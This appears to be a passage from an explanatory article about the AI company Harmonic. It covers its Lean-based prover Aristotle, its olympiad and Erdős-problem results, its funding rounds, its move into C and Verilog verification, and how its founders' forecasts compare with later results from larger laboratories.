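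OpenAI also reached gold-medal level in 2025 without relying on formal proofs. Its team used general-purpose reinforcement learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Training on mathematics may still help in other areas, but a company evidently doesn't have to specialize in formal mathematics to build an AI that is good at math.

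The founders disagree about how widely the skill will transfer. Achim expects it to extend to anything quantitative and logical, including software, where engineers already reason about what a program will do with each input. Tenev also includes history essays, which is much harder to believe. He credits mathematics with making his own essays great, and hopes it will do the same for Aristotle's.

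## What has Harmonic achieved, and what is Tenev's part in it?

### Tenev's post

Achim is Harmonic's chief executive, and Tenev is its executive chairman. Stanford Law School lists that post separately from Tenev's three at Robinhood. Harmonic describes itself in press releases as "backed by Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev and led by CEO Tudor Achim", which suggests that Tenev put in money as well as time. Both men were on the board by 2024.

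Tenev's part in the research is less clear. Harmonic's main technical paper, *Aristotle* (2025), names "The Harmonic Team" as its author and lists Tenev among the contributors. The list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show what any of them did. When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked how the system improves, Achim answered.

Tenev clearly brought in investors. Sequoia had known him for years when it led Harmonic's first large funding round. Hammer of Index Ventures, who had backed Robinhood in 2013, became an observer on Harmonic's board.

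### How Aristotle finds a proof

In Lean, an author can leave a gap in a proof by typing `sorry`. The first part of Aristotle takes a file with such gaps and searches for proofs to fill them. A large language model proposes a next step, and Lean carries it out and returns what remains to be proved. The same model also estimates how promising each position is, so the search focuses on the better ones. Chess and Go programs choose moves in a similar way.

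A step in a proof, unlike a move in a game, can create several tasks. Suppose Aristotle has to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A natural step is to treat even n and odd n separately. Aristotle must then prove both cases, but any one method that works is enough for each. It therefore picks the most promising step and tackles the hardest-looking case first, because proving an easy case doesn't help if the hard one fails. It also tries to disprove each goal, and if it succeeds, it can abandon that route.

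The second part proposes intermediate results, called lemmas. A language model writes a proof in ordinary prose, breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs, and translates the statements of those lemmas into Lean. The model then uses Lean's error messages to correct the statements. The search tries to prove the lemmas and finally the theorem. If the search fails, the model keeps the lemmas it proved and suggests new ones.

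The result can be correct even when the prose is wrong. In one attempt at a contest problem, Aristotle wrote that a sequence of positive whole numbers was "strictly decreasing" and would eventually become constant, which is impossible because each term of a strictly decreasing sequence is smaller than the last. The prose conflated three meanings of "decreasing", and Aristotle repaired the argument while writing the Lean version.

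A separate program, Yuclid, solves plane geometry problems outside Lean. It alternates between applying geometric rules and solving equations about lengths and angles. One fact it can use is that, for any four points in a plane with A different from B and C different from D, the lines AB and CD are perpendicular exactly when

AC² + BD² = AD² + BC².

If A and C are the same point, this becomes Pythagoras' theorem. The formula lets Yuclid turn a question about a right angle into a calculation with lengths.

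On the hardest problems, Harmonic also retrains the model between rounds of attempts. An attempt that fails to prove the theorem may still prove several lemmas, and the model can learn from those. This partly avoids the problem Achim described, that Lean rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Human contestants needed five perfect scores for a gold medal, so the paper's phrase "gold-medal-equivalent" is fair. None of the other AI systems that reached this level solved the sixth problem either.

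Aristotle worked under quite different conditions from the contestants. Contestants read the problems in prose and work alone in two sessions of four and a half hours. Harmonic's staff translated each problem into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an unknown value, a language model with programming tools first suggested answers for Aristotle to prove. Harmonic ran many copies of a model with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in parallel, and retrained the model on its own attempts. The paper's account of the evaluation mentions no time limit.

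Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level, using a version of its Gemini model with extra training in mathematics. Both companies' systems wrote their solutions in prose, which human judges marked. Harmonic instead needed people to translate the problems beforehand. This approach is better for a long proof, since translating the statement is usually much less work than checking every step.

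Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* calls Aristotle "the first model" to produce formally verified solutions to five of the six problems. But in Harmonic's technical paper, the team writes that Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, reached a gold-medal score with formal solutions at the same time as Aristotle.

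### From contest problems to research

Tao, Tenev's former teacher, had written a version of his analysis textbook in Lean. In one early test outside contests, Harmonic gave Aristotle the exercises from a few chapters. Aristotle found that four were false as written, supplied counterexamples, and proved the rest.

Harmonic has made larger claims about the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* says a test version of Aristotle solved several that had been open for decades. The best-known case, from late 2025, is problem 124 in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue. Aristotle proved the easier of the problem's two versions.

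The problem starts with a list of different whole numbers, each at least 3. If d₁ to dᵣ are the numbers, they must satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The list 3, 4, 7 qualifies, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of 3, powers of 4 and powers of 7, using each power of a given number at most once. In the version Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of each. So 15 can be written as 9 + (4 + 1) + 1, where the 9 is a power of 3, the 4 and the first 1 are powers of 4, and the last 1 is a power of 7.

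This version has a short proof. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If each term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it, the sums leave no gaps. For any term M, the powers of d smaller than M add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding this up over every d in the list gives at least M − 1, so the condition holds.

The harder version, which Erdős posed with three co-authors, leaves out 1 and possibly other small powers. It also requires that the numbers in the list have no common factor, because without 1, a list of even numbers could never produce an odd sum. The list of powers for 3, 4 and 7 then begins with 3, so the short argument fails at the first term. Aristotle did prove a statement that people had listed as open, but mathematicians had probably overlooked the easy version rather than failed to prove it.

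Aristotle did badly in a harder test reported in *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about a rival system of the same name. The rival's developers gave both systems two research papers and asked for complete Lean proofs of the main theorems. On the first paper, Aristotle worked for 40 hours and left two gaps, both at the deepest points of the argument. On the second, about Erdős problem 1196, it worked for 24 hours and produced a 24-line file whose only theorem was unproved, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. LeanMarathon completed the proofs for both papers, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines.

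A developer's comparison with a competitor deserves some suspicion, and an earlier version of LeanMarathon also stalled, with 26 gaps. But the files clearly show which proofs are complete, and Aristotle's reports did identify what was missing.

Aristotle has been more useful for smaller pieces of a proof. In *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), outside researchers verified a fast method for multiplying large numbers. They wrote the lemma statements, and Aristotle filled in a significant part of the proof code.

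### Three funding rounds

Harmonic has announced three large funding rounds. The valuations for the first two come from Verdict and Harmonic's *Kleiner Perkins Leads Round at $875M Valuation of Math-Based AI Venture*.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $75 million | Sequoia Capital | $325 million |
| July 2025 | $100 million | Kleiner Perkins | $875 million |
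| November 2025 | $120 million | Ribbit Capital | $1.45 billion |

Harmonic's valuation more than quadrupled in 14 months, although the company was still "pre-revenue" at the end of that period, according to LexisNexis' *Robinhood CEO’s math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion*. Investors were paying for the team and the prospect of a product.

Nvidia's venture arm joined the November round at the same valuation, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026) shows, so the investment Axios reported in January 2026 was not a fourth round. Harmonic probably raised no later round before the end of October 2026, because KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* still used the November figures then.

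### Checking software and chips

On 27 October 2026, Harmonic began selling Aristotle as a tool for checking programs in C, a language common in operating systems and devices, and chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. This returned Lean to its original purpose of proving that software behaves as intended. Harmonic had earlier reported a score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark.

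Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, illustrates the method with Heartbleed, a famous flaw in software that protects internet connections. A computer could send a server a short message labeled as much longer and request it back. The server didn't check the length, so it returned the message followed by whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords.

To rule this out, an engineer can write in English that the response is never longer than the request. Aristotle turns that sentence into a Lean theorem, and an ordinary compiler, with no AI in it, translates the C code into Lean. Aristotle then searches for a proof and reports the property as proved, refuted or unresolved. If the property is refuted, Aristotle also gives an input that makes the program fail.

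As in mathematics, the weak point is the statement of the theorem. If Aristotle mistranslates the English sentence, or the engineer forgets to ask about another danger, the program can pass verification and still be unsafe.

Harmonic's Aristotle recreated an algorithm from the plasma control system at DIII-D, a US fusion laboratory in San Diego. Working from a research paper and a 254-word prompt, it took four hours to write the algorithm in C and produce a matching Verilog version. According to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026), the researchers say Aristotle proved on its first attempt that the two versions agree bit for bit. The proof doesn't show that either version follows the physics in the paper, because both could contain the same error.

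A separate exercise at the laboratory is better evidence of practical value. Aristotle found several rare errors in Verilog that the laboratory was already using in an instrument. The researchers say finding them by hand could have taken days. The chip company Tensordyne also reports good results, though Harmonic chose which testimonials to publish.

Customers pay for what they use, with no licence fee, but Harmonic did not disclose a price at the launch. It also offers to install Aristotle on a customer's own computers, which should appeal to companies that want to keep their designs on their own systems.

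Google DeepMind entered the same field two weeks later. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AI agents that proved in Lean that the core protections of the messaging app Signal work, down to the individual machine instructions. The agents did not modify Signal's code. The paper gives the proof's length as more than three million lines, while the technical report, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), gives it as about 6.5 million. By either count, the job was far larger than the DIII-D exercise.

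### Tenev's forecasts and the large laboratories

On Sequoia Capital's podcast in September 2024, the hosts asked Tenev for quick guesses about when AI would reach certain goals. His answers can now be compared with what has happened since.

| Goal | Tenev's guess | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the IMO | "Maybe 2024" | Harmonic and others reached gold-medal level in 2025 |
| Navier–Stokes | Perhaps 2026 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
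| Riemann hypothesis | 2029 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026 |

Tenev's guess for the Olympiad was a year too early. The 2024 contest took place in July, so he either recorded the interview before then or guessed a date that had already passed. He was right about Navier–Stokes, a problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, but his guess for the Riemann hypothesis was three years too late. He also guessed that people and AI would first solve a Millennium Prize problem together in 2028, and that AI would first solve one alone in 2029. Those dates seem inconsistent with his guess of 2026 for Navier–Stokes, which is one of the prize problems.

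For Harmonic, it matters more whose AI made the progress. The hosts had asked when "you" would win the IMO, and Achim said that in the best case mathematicians would use Harmonic's tool to solve all the Millennium Prize problems. Instead, about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Anthropic's general-purpose model did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

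That second proof closely resembles the founders' thought experiment about an AI proof too long for anyone to read. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean community certified it the next day.

The founders were right about the form such a proof would take, but this gave Harmonic little protection from competitors. Lean and mathlib are free, so a larger laboratory can use the same checker with a stronger model and far more computing power. Harmonic is unlikely to regain the lead in pure mathematics with these tools. It would probably do better to sell verification to engineers for their own code, where convenience and confidentiality matter as well as ability, though Google DeepMind has shown that it can do the hard part of that work too.
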